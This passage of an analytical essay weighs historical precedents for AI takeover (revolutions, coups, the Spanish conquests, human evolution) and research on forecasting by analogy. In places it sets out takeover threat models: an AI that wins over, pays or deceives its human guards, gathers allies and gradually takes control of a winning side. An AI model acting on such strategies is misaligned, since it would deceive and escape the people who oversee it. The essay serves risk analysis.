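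Human revolutionaries also have motives that an AI might lack. Kuran suggests that new rulers become repressive partly because they remember how quickly their predecessors' support vanished and fear the same could happen to them. Others enjoy power or want revenge. The examples therefore can't show how much of the power-seeking came from power being useful for achieving goals, a reason an AI could share, and how much came from human motives. The argument that AI might seek power has to rest on the usefulness of power and on how AI systems behave in tests.

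Loss of control is easier to find in the history of revolutions. Louis XVI summoned the Estates-General, a national assembly, in 1789 because he needed money, and revolutionaries executed him less than four years later. Maximilien Robespierre, who had demanded the king's death, was guillotined in 1794. In Iran, many secular liberals and leftists helped overthrow the shah, and Khomeini's followers then drove them from power.

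These leaders lost control mostly because they depended on allies who shared their enemy but not their aims. Once the enemy was gone, the allies fought each other. Something similar could happen to a group of companies, investors and governments that agreed only on the need to beat a rival to advanced AI. These revolutions are a poor model of a company losing control of its own AI system, because the company trained the system and can inspect it, however imperfectly. Miller's examples of hired armies are closer. The sultans of Egypt bought boys, cut them off from their families and trained them as a loyal cavalry, the Mamluks, who then took over the state. The sultans had shaped their soldiers' upbringing but still misjudged what the soldiers would do once they held the forts and the treasury.

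### Attempts that fail

In 1956 Fidel Castro landed in Cuba with about 80 men. The army killed or captured most of them, but he was in power a little over two years later. Che Guevara, who had fought alongside him, took about 50 fighters to Bolivia a decade later, and the Bolivian army captured and killed him in 1967. Someone who studied only successful revolutions would miss Bolivia and could conclude from Cuba that a few dozen determined people can take a country.

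Suppose 100 small, determined groups try to overthrow a government and five succeed. All five are small and determined, but so are the 95 that failed, so these qualities do not explain why the five succeeded. To find out what does, a researcher has to compare the groups that succeeded with those that failed.

Political scientists have compiled lists of coups that include failed attempts. *Global Instances of Coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011), by Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne, lists 457 attempts, about half of which succeeded. If there were around 140 independent countries on average over those years, a given country had about a 5% chance of a coup attempt each year, and about half that chance of a successful one.

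In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 mass campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time, and violent ones 26%. By Chenoweth's later count, the success rates since 2010 were about a third for nonviolent campaigns and less than a tenth for violent ones. A base rate can therefore change a great deal within a few decades, even for events of the same kind.

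These figures are a poor basis for forecasting that an AI's attempt to seize power would have a 50% chance of success, or 26%. Powell and Thyne count only open attempts by soldiers or other members of the state's elite, who already command people and weapons. They leave out plots that the police discovered early, which makes the success rate look higher. They also count a coup as successful if the plotters hold power for seven days, which is a weak test for anyone worried about permanent rule.

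The success rate for a single attempt can also understate the danger, because a group that fails may try again, as the Bolsheviks did when they succeeded in October after failing in July. If each attempt had a 26% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts would be 95%. Real attempts are not independent, because governments learn from them. Data on coups can't show whether AI developers would learn as much from a failed attempt, or whether they would stop using the system that made it.

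### Soldiers, officials and engineers

Revolutions succeed when people who used to obey the government stop doing so. The Petrograd garrison, the Romanian army and the shah's conscripts all had far more weapons than the crowds they faced. Miller's catalogue includes a small, modern case, the OpenAI board's dismissal of its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. More than 90% of the staff threatened to resign, and he was back within five days. Altman could return only because hundreds of engineers took his side, although Miller presents the episode as one person outmanoeuvring an institution.

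An AI that still needed people to guard its data centres and repair its power supply would face the same constraint. It would have to win them over, pay them or deceive them, and Kuran's thresholds would apply to them as they did to the shah's soldiers. If machines did this work, the constraint would disappear, and past revolutions would no longer be much evidence for or against the AI's success.

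A revolution also changes who rules without making the rulers more capable. Taking power in 1917 did not make the Bolsheviks better at running an army, so they hired tens of thousands of the tsar's former officers to fight the civil war. That dependence limited what they could do and gave others bargaining power. An AI that was still improving itself might need less help every month. Revolutionaries also quarrel, grow old and die, and the state the Bolsheviks founded collapsed in 1991. Revolutions are therefore weak evidence that an AI takeover could be reversed.

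### Politics during rapid AI progress

The analogy is much stronger when those taking power are human. Suppose AI advances quickly, remains under human control, and puts large numbers of people out of work. The soldiers, officials, voters and protesters would still be human, as they were in 1789 and 1979, with the same reasons to hide their opinions and the same habit of watching what others do.

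*The AI Takeoff Political Economy* expects turbulent politics. It notes that AI is best at coding and at routine analysis and writing, which threatens white-collar workers, especially young professionals. In the United States, the longshoremen's union blocked port automation, and the people AI displaces would be richer, more numerous and more visible than dock workers. Trust in governments and technology companies is already low. The essay warns that movements against AI could bring down fairly stable governments, and that countries afraid of being left behind might resort to sabotage or war.

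Goldstone's theory partly supports the concern about young professionals. Educated people who expect good careers and can't get them are the kind of frustrated elite that he thought most likely to turn against a state. Rural labourers rioted against threshing machines in 1830, but they had little influence over the government. Unemployed lawyers, programmers and civil servants would have better connections and more experience of organising. But Goldstone also thought a state was in most danger when it was short of money, which is a reason to doubt the concern. If AI made the economy much larger and the government could tax the gains, it could afford to compensate people who lost out.

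Wealthy democracies have also rarely collapsed. Adam Przeworski and colleagues found that between 1950 and 1990 no democracy collapsed in a country richer than Argentina had been in 1975. This may be partly because secret ballots let people express discontent safely, so it is less likely to build up unseen. But nearly everyone in those countries could hope to earn a living from their work. If wealth protected democracy because citizens had a lot to lose, AI might remove that protection by taking their jobs, even in a country richer than ever.

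Political upheaval could also affect whether an intelligence explosion happens. *The AI Takeoff Political Economy* compares AI with nuclear power, whose growth in the United States stalled after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. AI companies need permits, electricity and government goodwill, all of which a hostile government could withhold. Fear of a foreign rival could just as easily persuade a government to speed up AI development. Revolutions are a reason to take sudden political change seriously when forecasting AI progress, but they don't show whether such change would speed up or slow down that progress.

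Both sides in such a conflict would also have AI. A government could use it to read millions of private messages and identify the people with the lowest thresholds before they met. Protesters could use it to find out how many others privately agreed with them. If automated weapons also replaced soldiers who might refuse to fire, the government would have less reason to fear a crowd than any regime that Skocpol or Kuran studied.

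## Conquests by small forces

The Bolsheviks had hundreds of thousands of members in the country they took over, but Hernán Cortés had about 500 men when he landed in Mexico in 1519, and he knew very little about the empire he meant to conquer. Its capital surrendered to him and his allies two years later.

Daniel Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020) used this conquest and two others to answer an argument against AI takeover. A new AI would begin with almost no money or soldiers. The argument holds that it could take over the world only if it had more power than everyone else combined, which would require godlike technology such as swarms of self-replicating nanobots. Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, replied that small forces had conquered large regions with much more modest advantages.

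### Mexico, Peru and the Indian Ocean

Cortés brought 13 horses and a few cannons to an empire of several million people. On his way inland he fought some local groups and allied with others. The Aztec emperor, Moctezuma, received him in the island capital, Tenochtitlan, and Cortés took him hostage and ruled through him. The governor of Cuba, whose orders Cortés had defied, then sent Pánfilo de Narváez to arrest him with a force about twice the size of Cortés's. Cortés defeated Narváez in a surprise attack and added the survivors to his army. In the summer of 1520 the people of Tenochtitlan drove the Spaniards out, killing many of them. Cortés returned in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, and the city surrendered in August.

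Francisco Pizarro entered the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. The emperor, Atahualpa, who had just won a civil war against his brother, agreed to a meeting. Pizarro's men ambushed his retinue and captured him, and Pizarro gave orders through him for months before killing him. The Spaniards then took the capital, Cuzco, with local help and ruled through puppet emperors. One of them, Manco Inca, rebelled and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but he could not retake Cuzco. The Spaniards completed the conquest only in 1572.

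In 1506, the third conqueror, Afonso de Albuquerque, helped plan a Portuguese takeover of the main ports around the Indian Ocean. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and some of his enemies had more cannons than he did. He took Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511, but his attack on Aden in 1513 failed, so he never closed the Red Sea route to his rivals. Kokotajlo therefore exaggerates when he says that Afonso completed the plan by 1513.

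### Better weapons and more experience

Kokotajlo thinks technology was necessary for these victories but not enough to explain them. He asks what would have happened if Cortés had given all his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them to use it and left. They would have known the country far better than he did, yet Kokotajlo doubts they would have conquered it. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk from June 2020, he adds that Spanish guns took two minutes to reload and that many Spaniards swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good.

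He guesses that the conquerors were also better at strategy and diplomacy because they had more practice. The Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands, and the Portuguese had spent about a century seizing ports and building forts along the African coast. Pizarro knew how Cortés had captured an emperor, while the Incas had never heard of the Aztecs' defeat.

Some military historians think the technological gap was much wider. John Guilmartin, who studied the fighting in Peru, gave more weight to steel weapons, horses and disciplined formations than to guns. Small groups of Spanish horsemen repeatedly broke far larger Inca forces on open ground. At sea, few ships in the Indian Ocean could match a Portuguese warship. An advantage can therefore be modest overall but overwhelming in one kind of fight, so "better but not much better" is a misleading description of the conquerors' advantage.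 Forecasters who use these cases should ask whether an AI would have a similarly lopsided advantage in something that decides conflicts, such as breaking into computer systems.

### The dispute over disease

Several readers, including the AI researcher Matthew Barnett, objected that disease was the main reason the conquests succeeded. Smallpox and other diseases from Europe, Asia and Africa were new to the Americas, where nobody had immunity. An epidemic killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac and his heir a few years before Pizarro arrived, and two of his other sons then fought a civil war. If epidemics had already broken these societies, the Spaniards' success is weak evidence of what a small force can do to a healthy one.

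Kokotajlo replied that disease did not help Afonso, who fought people with much the same diseases as the Portuguese, and that even a devastated empire vastly outnumbered its attackers. If an empire of 5 million people lost 90% of them, the remaining 500,000 would still outnumber 500 invaders by a thousand to one.

The first reply is weaker than it looks because Afonso's conquests were much smaller.

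| Conqueror | His own soldiers | Epidemic among the defenders | Early gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortés, 1519–1521 | About 500, later 1,000 | From 1520 | The Aztec capital |
| Pizarro, from 1532 | 168 at first | Before he arrived | The Inca capital and control of the emperor |
| Afonso, 1506–1513 | Usually about 1,000 | None | Several ports |

None of the three overthrew a large empire without an epidemic. Kokotajlo fairly points out that Malacca was a state in its own right, with far more people and soldiers than Afonso had. But holding a port from the sea is much easier than ruling the land behind it.

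Under the second reply, a population that has lost 90% of its people is equivalent to an orderly empire one-tenth the size. Barnett answered that such a population would hardly be a functioning state, with its leaders dead and many survivors sick or starving. Fewer than 90% of people died during the conquest of Mexico, which weakens both the objection and the reply.

The order of events in Mexico gives some support to each side. Cortés had captured Moctezuma and won his most important allies before smallpox arrived, so disease can't explain those successes. But the Aztecs drove him out of Tenochtitlan before the epidemic reached the city, and he defeated them only afterwards. Smallpox killed Moctezuma's successor within months. It also killed allied rulers, and Cortés influenced who replaced them.

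Kokotajlo at first accepted part of the criticism and limited his conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption". He later withdrew the caveat, saying that three long history books had confirmed his original view. He should have kept it, at least for Mexico and Peru. One of the books, William Prescott's account from the 1840s, draws heavily on the conquerors' own reports. Kokotajlo also argued that the caveat would make little difference because civil wars and other upheavals are common. They are, but few coincide with an epidemic to which the whole population is vulnerable.

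Disease probably helped the Spaniards keep power even more than it helped them win it. Further epidemics struck Mexico later in the century, killing many of the people who might have expelled them, while settlers kept arriving from Spain.

### The army outside Tenochtitlan

Spaniards made up fewer than 1% of the attackers at the siege of Tenochtitlán, according to the historian Matthew Restall (*The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán*, Oxford University Press, 2021). Kokotajlo's figures for the final assault put the share between 0.5% and 1.2%. Most of the other attackers spoke Nahuatl, the Aztecs' language, and many had been subjects of the empire. Kokotajlo estimates that the defenders had between 80,000 and 300,000 warriors, so the two armies may have been about the same size.

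The most important allies came from Tlaxcala, a city-state that had resisted the Aztecs for decades. The archaeologist David Carballo argues in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that the conquest would have been impossible without native help. The Tlaxcalans first fought the Spaniards, then allied with them and gave them tens of thousands of experienced warriors, local knowledge, food and a safe place to retreat to. Their rulers also offered their daughters in marriage to seal the alliance, according to the University of Texas Libraries' *Invasion of Mexico*.

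This evidence also complicates the idea that Cortés won through superior cunning. His interpreter Malintzin, an enslaved woman given to him by Maya rulers, was known for turning enemies into allies, so some of the diplomatic skill was hers. The Tlaxcalans were using the Spaniards to defeat an old enemy. The story of Cortés's brilliance comes largely from Cortés and his soldiers. Carballo, quoted in Discover's *The Fall of the Aztec Empire*, calls it "Spanish men aggrandizing their own story".

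The allies did misjudge what would happen after the victory. Carballo explains that a dominant city-state in the region usually taxed the places it defeated and let them run their own politics and religion. The allies had no reason to expect an empire that would rule them directly.

Even so, that control came slowly. Restall says that when the city surrendered, the thousand or so Spaniards in Mexico were very far from controlling it, while Tlaxcala and another city-state, Tetzcoco, were well placed to dominate the region. Campaigns in and around the former empire lasted another 26 years, and native soldiers continued to outnumber Spanish ones. The Tlaxcalans kept some self-government for the rest of the century and continued to fight in Spain's wars. Kokotajlo's claim that Cortés "ruled the place" two years after invading it is therefore exaggerated.

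### How Japan kept its independence

Japan also faced foreigners with better weapons, but it adapted in time. Its rulers had shut out Europeans and Americans since the early seventeenth century, except for a small Dutch trading port near Nagasaki, according to Macmillan's *Introduction to Thinking Through Sources 19*. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American warships to demand access to Japanese ports. Reformers overthrew the shogunate government in 1868 and began the Meiji period. They modelled their navy on Britain's and their army on Germany's, and sent observers abroad to study other institutions, according to passages from Jared Diamond's *Upheaval* in Isegoria's *Meiji Japan’s borrowing from the West was massive, conscious, and planned* (2019). In 1905 Japan defeated Russia, a European great power.

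Kokotajlo has suggested that Japan did better than the Aztecs partly because it was better informed. The Dutch had warned the Japanese government that Perry was coming. This explanation would fit his view that experience matters, though he doubts that better information was the main reason.

China also had plenty of information about the West but responded much more slowly. *Best Practices and Elite Belief* (Haym and Motin, 2025) attributes this to China's long dominance of its region, which led its leaders and officials to trust their traditional methods, even though China had the stronger central government at the start. Japan had long been the weaker country, so its elites were readier to copy what worked elsewhere. If this explanation is right, countries with a long record of success could be the slowest to respond to AI. However, two countries are too few to establish this, and they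 differed in many other ways.

Japan also had far more time than the Aztecs. It defeated Russia 52 years after Perry arrived, while Tenochtitlan fell about two years after Cortés landed. Perry wanted trade and access to ports, not an empire in Japan, and the Japanese had already lived with smallpox for centuries. With so many differences, the comparison can't show which one saved Japan. Japan's case does show that a society can survive an encounter with stronger powers if it has time to copy them, but rapid AI progress could leave much less time than Japan had.

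### Starting strength, allies and the odds

Kokotajlo set out to refute the claim that a conqueror must start out stronger than everyone else combined, and he succeeds. Cortés began with a tiny fraction of his enemy's soldiers and ended on the winning side, and one counterexample is enough. But by the final battle Cortés's side had become roughly as large as the enemy's, so the conquest of Mexico doesn't show that a force can win a war like this while remaining small.

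We can't estimate the probability of AI takeover from these conquests. They aren't independent, because all three set out from neighbouring countries within about thirty years of each other, and Pizarro copied Cortés. Kokotajlo also found the third by looking for another success, a search that would miss failures such as Narváez's later expedition into the interior of Florida, which only four of about 300 men survived. Even a complete list of expeditions would only give a success rate for sixteenth-century Europeans, who conquered particular regions and never the whole world. Like the events in Miller's wider catalogue, these cases show only that such events are possible. Kokotajlo says they prove nothing about AI, and concludes only that takeover by a small AI is less implausible than some people think.

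Allies make takeover easier in one way, because an AI that had them would not have to fight all of humanity at once. In his talk, Kokotajlo describes conquest as persuading people to obey, with each victory bringing more allies for the next battle. An AI could help one government or company defeat a rival, as the Spaniards helped Tlaxcala, and gradually take control of the winning side. People today are at least as divided as the city-states of Mexico were, and some might accept such help even if they knew the risk.

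But a conqueror who needs allies can lose them. In late June 1521 the defenders of Tenochtitlan captured 68 Spaniards in one battle and executed them on top of the main temple. Tens of thousands of Cortés's allies went home and returned in July only after the defenders had retreated. An AI that depended on people could likewise lose their support after a single visible failure, or once they discovered its goals.

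## The evolution of human intelligence

The Spaniards and the Aztecs had the same kind of brain. A superintelligence would differ from people much more than those two groups differed from each other, so some writers look instead to the rise of humans over other animals. There are now about 8 billion people and at most about 300,000 chimpanzees, and the chimpanzees' survival depends largely on what people do with the forests they live in. The evolution of human intelligence is the only known case in which a gain in general intelligence changed which species controls the planet.

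This makes human evolution a strong existence proof, but people disagree about what caused the change. Eliezer Yudkowsky attributes it mostly to better brains, while Robin Hanson and many researchers on cultural evolution attribute it mostly to the knowledge that people share and pass on. The two explanations lead to different forecasts for AI.

### Brains that tripled in size

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated about six million years ago. The table gives rough averages for brain volume since then. Individuals varied widely, and the earliest *Homo erectus* had smaller brains than later ones.

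| | Earliest fossils | Brain volume |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | Living species | 400 cm³ |
| *Australopithecus* | 4 million years ago | 450 cm³ |
| *Homo erectus* | 2 million years ago | 900 cm³ |
| Neanderthals | 400,000 years ago | 1,450 cm³ |
| *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 years ago | 1,350 cm³ |

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) says that brains grew fourfold over five million years. This is a little high, but his argument depends only on the growth being small. Some people expect an intelligence explosion to stall because each further gain in intelligence would require exponentially more computing power. Yudkowsky replies that evolution got from *Australopithecus* to people who landed on the Moon without making brains a hundred times larger. He thinks most of the improvement came from better organisation of the brain, which he compares to better software.

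He also argues that extra brainpower continued to be useful. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation allows it to do the same work with 19%. If more thinking were of little use, natural selection would favor using the saved energy elsewhere, perhaps in the immune system, and brains would shrink. Instead, brains grew as they became more efficient, so more thinking must have been worth the energy it used.

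The mathematics of natural selection points the same way. If a mutation raises the number of surviving offspring by a fraction s, it has roughly a 2s chance of spreading through the whole population. In a population of N, this takes about

2 ln(N) / s generations

In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance of spreading through the whole population, which takes 875 generations. If later improvements to the brain had brought only a hundredth of that advantage, each would have had a 0.06% chance and taken 87,500 generations, or about two million years, so brain evolution would almost have stopped. Yudkowsky concludes that improvements can't have become much less valuable as brains got better.

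Both arguments rely on reproductive success, which is a poor measure of intelligence. Yudkowsky accepts that a tiny mental advantage can lead to many more children if everyone wants the cleverest partner. Culture could have a similar effect, because a better memory is more useful to someone whose neighbours have more to teach. The reproductive benefit of a larger brain could therefore have risen even if each increase in size added less ability than the last.

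Yudkowsky also points out that millions of species are poisonous and none dominates the others by poison, while a single species dominates by intelligence. If brains had become steadily harder to improve, he argues, other species should have nearly caught up. But some did, including Neanderthals, who had brains at least as large as ours and survived until about 40,000 years ago, when *Homo sapiens* replaced them and absorbed some of their genes. The gap between people and chimpanzees looks so wide partly because every species in between has died out.

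A selection effect could also distort the record, since nobody can study evolution on planets where intelligence never appeared. Yudkowsky imagines lockpickers who have five hours to open five locks, each of which takes ten hours or more on average. Nearly all of them fail. The few who succeed will usually have spent similar amounts of time on each lock, even if one was ten times as hard as another. By this reasoning, an extremely unlikely step in evolution should take up a large share of the Earth's history. The four million years since *Australopithecus* make up only about 0.1% of that history, so human evolution in this period probably didn't require an extremely unlikely step, though earlier evolution may have.

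### Knowledge that people share

In a 2011 public debate included in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Hanson said the obvious difference between people and chimpanzees was that people could use language to pass on what they learned and add to it. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich likewise told CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, that humans owe their success to their "unique ability to learn from others, not to our raw brainpower".

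One of his examples is Sir John Franklin's 1845 Arctic expedition. Ice trapped the ships near King William Island, and Franklin and all 128 of his men died. Inuit families lived in the same region because they had inherited ways of hunting seals, building snow houses and sewing warm clothes. The comparison is not quite fair, since more than a hundred men needed food at once in a place that supported only small groups. Still, the sailors didn't work out how to live there, despite having human brains and years of supplies.

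Henrich calls human societies "collective brains" and argues that larger and better connected populations accumulate knowledge faster. A calculation in his book *The Secret of Our Success* shows why. In one imaginary tribe, each person has a one in ten chance of making a certain invention but only one friend to learn from. In another, the chance is one in a thousand but everyone has ten friends. If a friend has the invention, a learner picks it up half the time. The share of the tribe that ends up with the invention, x, is then

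x = a + (1 − a) × [1 − (1 − x/2)ⁿ]

where a is the chance of inventing it alone and n is the number of friends. This gives 18% for the clever tribe and 99.9% for the sociable one.

The timing also favours culture as the explanation, because humans gained most of their power over other species after their brains had stopped growing. Brains reached their modern size about 300,000 years ago, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago, so people spent 96% of that time as foragers. A commenter on *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough*, a 2023 forum post, adds that farming began independently in six places. A new mutation for cleverness is unlikely to have appeared in all six.

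But culture only helps a brain that can absorb it. Henrich's calculation assumes that both tribes learn equally well from their friends, whereas a chimpanzee could not learn algebra however many friends it had. In the 2011 debate Yudkowsky brought up Kanzi, a bonobo who grew up among researchers and picked up human symbols by watching them teach his mother. Kanzi learned a remarkable amount for an ape, but not enough to do science. MacLean (2016) distinguishes how culture changed human thinking from how humans became so cultural in the first place. A change in individual brains could explain how humans became so cultural, even if culture produced most of the later gains in human thinking.

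### Toddlers, apes and monkeys

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested whether humans are cleverer than apes in general or mainly better at learning from others. They gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The physical tests involved finding hidden rewards, comparing quantities and using tools. The social tests involved following a person's gaze, understanding gestures and copying a solution. In one social test, an experimenter showed how to open a plastic tube with a reward inside. The children tended to copy the method, while the apes tried to bite or smash the tube open.

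Children and chimpanzees both got about two-thirds of the physical tests right. On the social tests, the children got about three-quarters right and the chimpanzees about a third. This fits the view of Tomasello (2007), a psychologist who helped run the study, that human thinking is special because people learn through one another and work together, not because each person has more brainpower.

The tie on the physical tests is less informative than it seems. Mongabay's *Toddlers have higher social cognition skills than apes* (2007) reports that the researchers chose an age at which children have about the same physical skills as chimpanzees. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the toddlers still had most of their mental development ahead of them. The study shows that social skills develop unusually early in humans, but it doesn't show that adult humans and adult chimpanzees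 reason equally well about the physical world.

The tests may also miss important differences in intelligence. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that 18 macaques and baboons, whose brains are less than half the size of a chimpanzee's, scored much like the apes. According to *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, ravens do about as well. If the tests barely distinguish chimpanzees from baboons or ravens, a tie between chimpanzees and toddlers is weak evidence that they are equally intelligent.

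Social learning and individual intelligence may not be separate. In *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016) compared two closely related species living in similar zoo conditions. Sumatran orangutans, which are more sociable in the wild, were better at solving problems than the more solitary Bornean ones. Forss and colleagues suggest that when animals have more chances to learn from each other, evolution also improves their ability to learn alone. If the same happened in humans, we can't divide their success into a share that came from brains and a share that came from culture.

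### One leading system or many

If better brains were the main reason humans left chimpanzees behind, the first AI system to cross some threshold could leave all the others behind too. Yudkowsky stresses that human genes did not spread to chimpanzees, so chimpanzees never caught up. In 2011 he thought AI projects were like separate species, since each wrote its own code and borrowed little from the rest, so he expected a single project to pull ahead of the whole world.

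If shared knowledge was the main cause, AI should improve fastest where many systems and companies learn from each other, and an isolated project should fall behind. Hanson compared a mind to New York, which is powerful because of everything in it and would gain little from a better street plan. He also saw the lead of early adopters shrink with each past transition. Early humans displaced their rivals almost completely because they couldn't share their advantage with other species. Farming spread about half through farmers taking over land and half through their neighbours copying them. The first places to industrialise gained an even smaller lead, because others could copy them and they needed trading partners. Three transitions are weak evidence of a trend, but his explanation, that information leaks more easily than genes, is plausible.

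These forecasts also depend on who shares knowledge with whom. A company could run a million copies of one AI system that share everything they learn with each other and nothing with competitors. Those copies would be a collective brain in Henrich's sense, yet the company could still pull far ahead, so the cultural explanation doesn't rule out a single winner. It also doesn't imply slow progress, because AI systems can copy files, whereas people took thousands of years to accumulate knowledge that they passed on through speech.

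A broad gain would not necessarily leave people in charge, either. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2008 that even if AI systems traded improvements with each other, a person could not install a better cortex. Many AI systems could advance together while people fell behind all of them.

Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, argues that people can't end up in the position of chimpanzees relative to AI, because humans have already made the step to understanding abstract concepts, which a species can only make once. Yudkowsky grants that there may be thresholds of this kind but doubts that humans are far past them, since many people try to learn linear algebra and fail. Vinding's argument is a good reason to think that people could follow an AI's explanation of its plans, but a weaker reason to think they could compete with it, because understanding an invention is much easier than inventing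 it.

### Learning lost at death

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, AI researcher Quintin Pope (2023) argues that it is a mistake to compare AI with human evolution and expect the same sudden leap in general ability. He describes evolution as having a fast inner loop, in which animals learned within their lifetimes, and a slow outer loop, in which genes changed from one generation to the next. When an animal died, nearly everything it had learned was lost.

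Pope estimates how much this wasted. If a brain updates itself twice a second for a generation of 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion updates while evolution makes one. If culture preserves just one part in 10,000 of what each generation learns, knowledge would still build up about 100,000 times as fast as it did through genes. Pope made up that fraction as an illustration, but the speedup would be large even if the fraction were a hundred times smaller. On this view, humans leapt ahead because culture preserved some of what each generation learned, without any sudden improvement in their brains.

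AI developers don't waste their computing power this way. They put most of it into training one large model, which keeps what it learns. They usually start each new model from scratch, but each uses far more computing power than the last. If every model uses ten times as much as the one before, all the earlier models together use only 11% as much as the newest, so even perfect reuse of that work would add little. Pope still thinks AI could advance quickly if it starts doing AI research or collecting its own training data, but he expects a smaller jump than humans got from culture.

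*We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, by Jan Kulveit, replies that animals were already passing on what they learned long before humans existed. Young animals imitate their parents, and beavers inherit dams. The loss of learning at death may therefore not have been what held animals back. Culture may instead have taken off because of one specific discovery, such as symbolic language, and a similar discovery could come suddenly in AI. A commenter answers that animals can't pass on much general knowledge about the world without language. This is a fair defence of Pope's account of the past, but it also makes language the crucial step, which is close to Kulveit's point.

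Kulveit also points to a loss in AI that resembles the one Pope describes. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, did not retain what a user had explained in an earlier conversation. Some later chatbots keep notes on past conversations, but notes are a poor substitute for experience. This loss occurs when people use AI, whereas Pope's argument covers how companies train it. If millions of copies could combine what they learned at work each day, their abilities might rise quickly without any change in how companies train new models. The jump would probably be much smaller than the human one, since AI systems already start with a great deal of what people have written down.

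Pope concludes that forecasters should not refer to evolution, even as an illustration. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, objects that the same standard would rule out most arguments from reference classes. If the human leap came from ending a waste that AI training avoids, Pope is right that the speed of the leap doesn't indicate how fast AI will progress. But chimpanzees lost control of their future whether the leap came from brains, culture or both, so Pope's objection doesn't affect that part of the precedent.

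## Experiments and track records of forecasting by analogy

Researchers have tested how much forecasters benefit from comparisons with past cases, though mostly on small questions such as how a pay dispute will end. A few predictions of accelerating progress are also old enough to check.

### Irrelevant reminders

Irrelevant comparisons can sway people's judgments. In *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), the psychologist Thomas Gilovich asked 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches to rate imaginary players. They gave higher ratings when a player's description included an irrelevant comparison with a professional in the same position.

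He then asked 42 political science students to advise on an imaginary international crisis. Some read about refugees fleeing in boxcars and a briefing in Winston Churchill Hall. Others read about refugees in small boats and a briefing in Dean Rusk Hall. Rusk was US secretary of state during the Vietnam War. Students who read the reminders of the Second World War favoured stronger intervention, although a building's name has no effect on whether intervention would work. The groups were small, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

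People also tend to remember unusual cases. *The least likely of times* (2005) reports experiments in which some people had to recall any event of a certain kind and others had to recall an unusual one. Both groups recalled equally unusual events, but only the first group then made extreme forecasts of how they would feel about a future event. Forecasting feelings is very different from forecasting technology, but a similar bias could explain why nuclear weapons come to mind so much more easily than technologies that improved smoothly.

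### Korea, Vietnam and swine flu

Governments rely heavily on analogies. *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) cites research which found that a third of the testimony at Senate hearings on the first US development-aid programme was based on analogies.

In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied why the United States sent large numbers of ground troops to Vietnam in 1965. He concluded that most decisions early in the war rested on forecasts from analogies, and that the Korean War was the most influential analogy. American troops had saved South Korea from a communist invasion in 1950, which suggested that they could save South Vietnam. But they had also drawn China into the Korean War by advancing towards its border. Khong thinks the memory of China's intervention explains why President Lyndon Johnson limited his attacks on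 North Vietnam even as he sent troops.

George Ball, a senior State Department official, warned that South Vietnam was not like South Korea, which had a more stable government, broad international support and an open invasion to repel. Ball thought France's defeat in Vietnam in 1954 was a better guide, and he was right. One war that ended badly can't show that analogies usually mislead governments, especially since Ball also relied on one. Officials may also choose a comparison to justify a decision they have already made. Khong replies that Johnson's advisers used the same comparisons in private, where they had no public to persuade.

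In *Thinking in Time* (1986), the historian Ernest May and the political scientist Richard Neustadt describe a precaution they taught. Before relying on a past case, officials should write down how it resembles the present one and how it differs. In 1976, for example, a young soldier in New Jersey died of a flu virus that resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic. The US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a pandemic that never came. The similarities included the type of virus and the death of a healthy young man. One difference was that doctors in 1976 had antibiotics for the bacterial pneumonia that often follows flu. Neustadt and May also recommend asking in advance which new facts would change the plan, as Russell Alexander, a doctor on the government's advisory panel, did about the vaccine.

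This advice is sensible, but Green and Armstrong found very little evidence that structured use of analogies improves forecasts. A system that used past cases to predict sales during shop promotions did no better than an expert buyer. In a study of 123 people predicting when they would finish a computer assignment, those who first thought of similar tasks were less overoptimistic.

### Structured analogies

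Green and Armstrong suspected that people usually find one analogy that supports their forecast and then stop looking. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for instance, approved an oil refinery in Maine after comparing the site only with Milford Haven, a port in Wales. Critics pointed out in 1986 that Milford Haven had not operated long enough to prove it was safe. Ten years later, a tanker ran aground nearby and spilled 70,000 tonnes of oil.

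Their alternative has five steps:

1. An administrator writes a short, accurate description of the situation and, if possible, a list of outcomes.
2. The administrator recruits at least five experts who are likely to know of similar situations.
3. Each expert describes as many analogies as possible, without yet considering how similar they are.
4. Each expert lists similarities and differences, rates the overall similarity of each analogy from 0 to 10, and matches its result to one of the listed outcomes.
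5. The administrator derives the forecast by a rule chosen beforehand, such as taking the outcome of the analogy with the highest rating.

One expert thought of three analogies for a hostile bid for a telephone company. A bank takeover, rated 8, matched a sale at about the original offer price. A merger of government agencies, rated 4, matched a sale at a much higher price, and a merger of two facilities, rated 3, matched the sale of the mobile business alone. The bank takeover had the highest rating, so the forecast was a sale at about the original price.

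Green and Armstrong tested the procedure on eight real conflicts, disguising any that experts might have recognised. The table gives the share of correct forecasts.

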